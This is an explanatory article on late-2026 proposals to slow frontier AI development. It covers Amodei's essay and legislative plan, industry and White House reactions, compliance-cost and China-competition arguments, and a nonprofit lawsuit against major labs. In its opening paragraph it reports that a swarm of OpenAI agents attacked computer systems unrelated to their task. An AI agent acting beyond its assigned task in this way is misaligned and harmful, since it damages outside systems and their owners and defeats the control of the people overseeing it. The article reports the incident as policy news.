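On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development, then seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Musk signed the letter calling for one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

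Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman and Hassabis also backed the call that day. Nine days later, xAI released Grok 4.7 with no known model card. On September 29, xAI and other companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes its voluntary commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Board oversight means little at SpaceX because Musk elects most of the board.

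xAI has not announced any delay for safety reasons, and in October SpaceX sharply raised its spending forecast. As in 2023, Musk has endorsed a slowdown for everyone without beginning one himself.

Amodei's November plan would turn these ideas into law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before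 each new step.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb fixed costs that makers of small custom models cannot. The concern is reasonable. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized October revenue but about 16% of FutureSearch's estimate of Mistral's annual revenue.

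Parts of the plan don't fit the charge, however. Lawmakers could exempt small developers with a threshold for training compute, as California's SB 53 does. A waiting period would most hurt the lab with the strongest unreleased model, which may well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause. Mowshowitz supports both positions, and a company seeking protection would be unlikely to take them. Karpf (2026) makes a better objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company winning the race should not set its pace. That objection supports having public officials write the rules rather than having no rules.

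Competition with China limits how far American labs can slow down alone. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, which has averaged about seven months by Epoch AI's measure. Lifland thinks safe superintelligence needs many years of slower progress, so he wants an early pause and an international agreement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that hastily adopting unreliable AI could itself weaken the United States against China.

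As of early December, Congress had passed none of this. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders warning that AI could threaten humanity.

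A court order would bind all five companies, so none would have to slow down alone, though the order would not bind Chinese labs. The nonprofits will probably struggle to get such an order. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property. An organization can sometimes meet that test by showing that it diverted resources to fight the practice. Even then, judges are reluctant to halt a whole industry over harm that has not yet happened.
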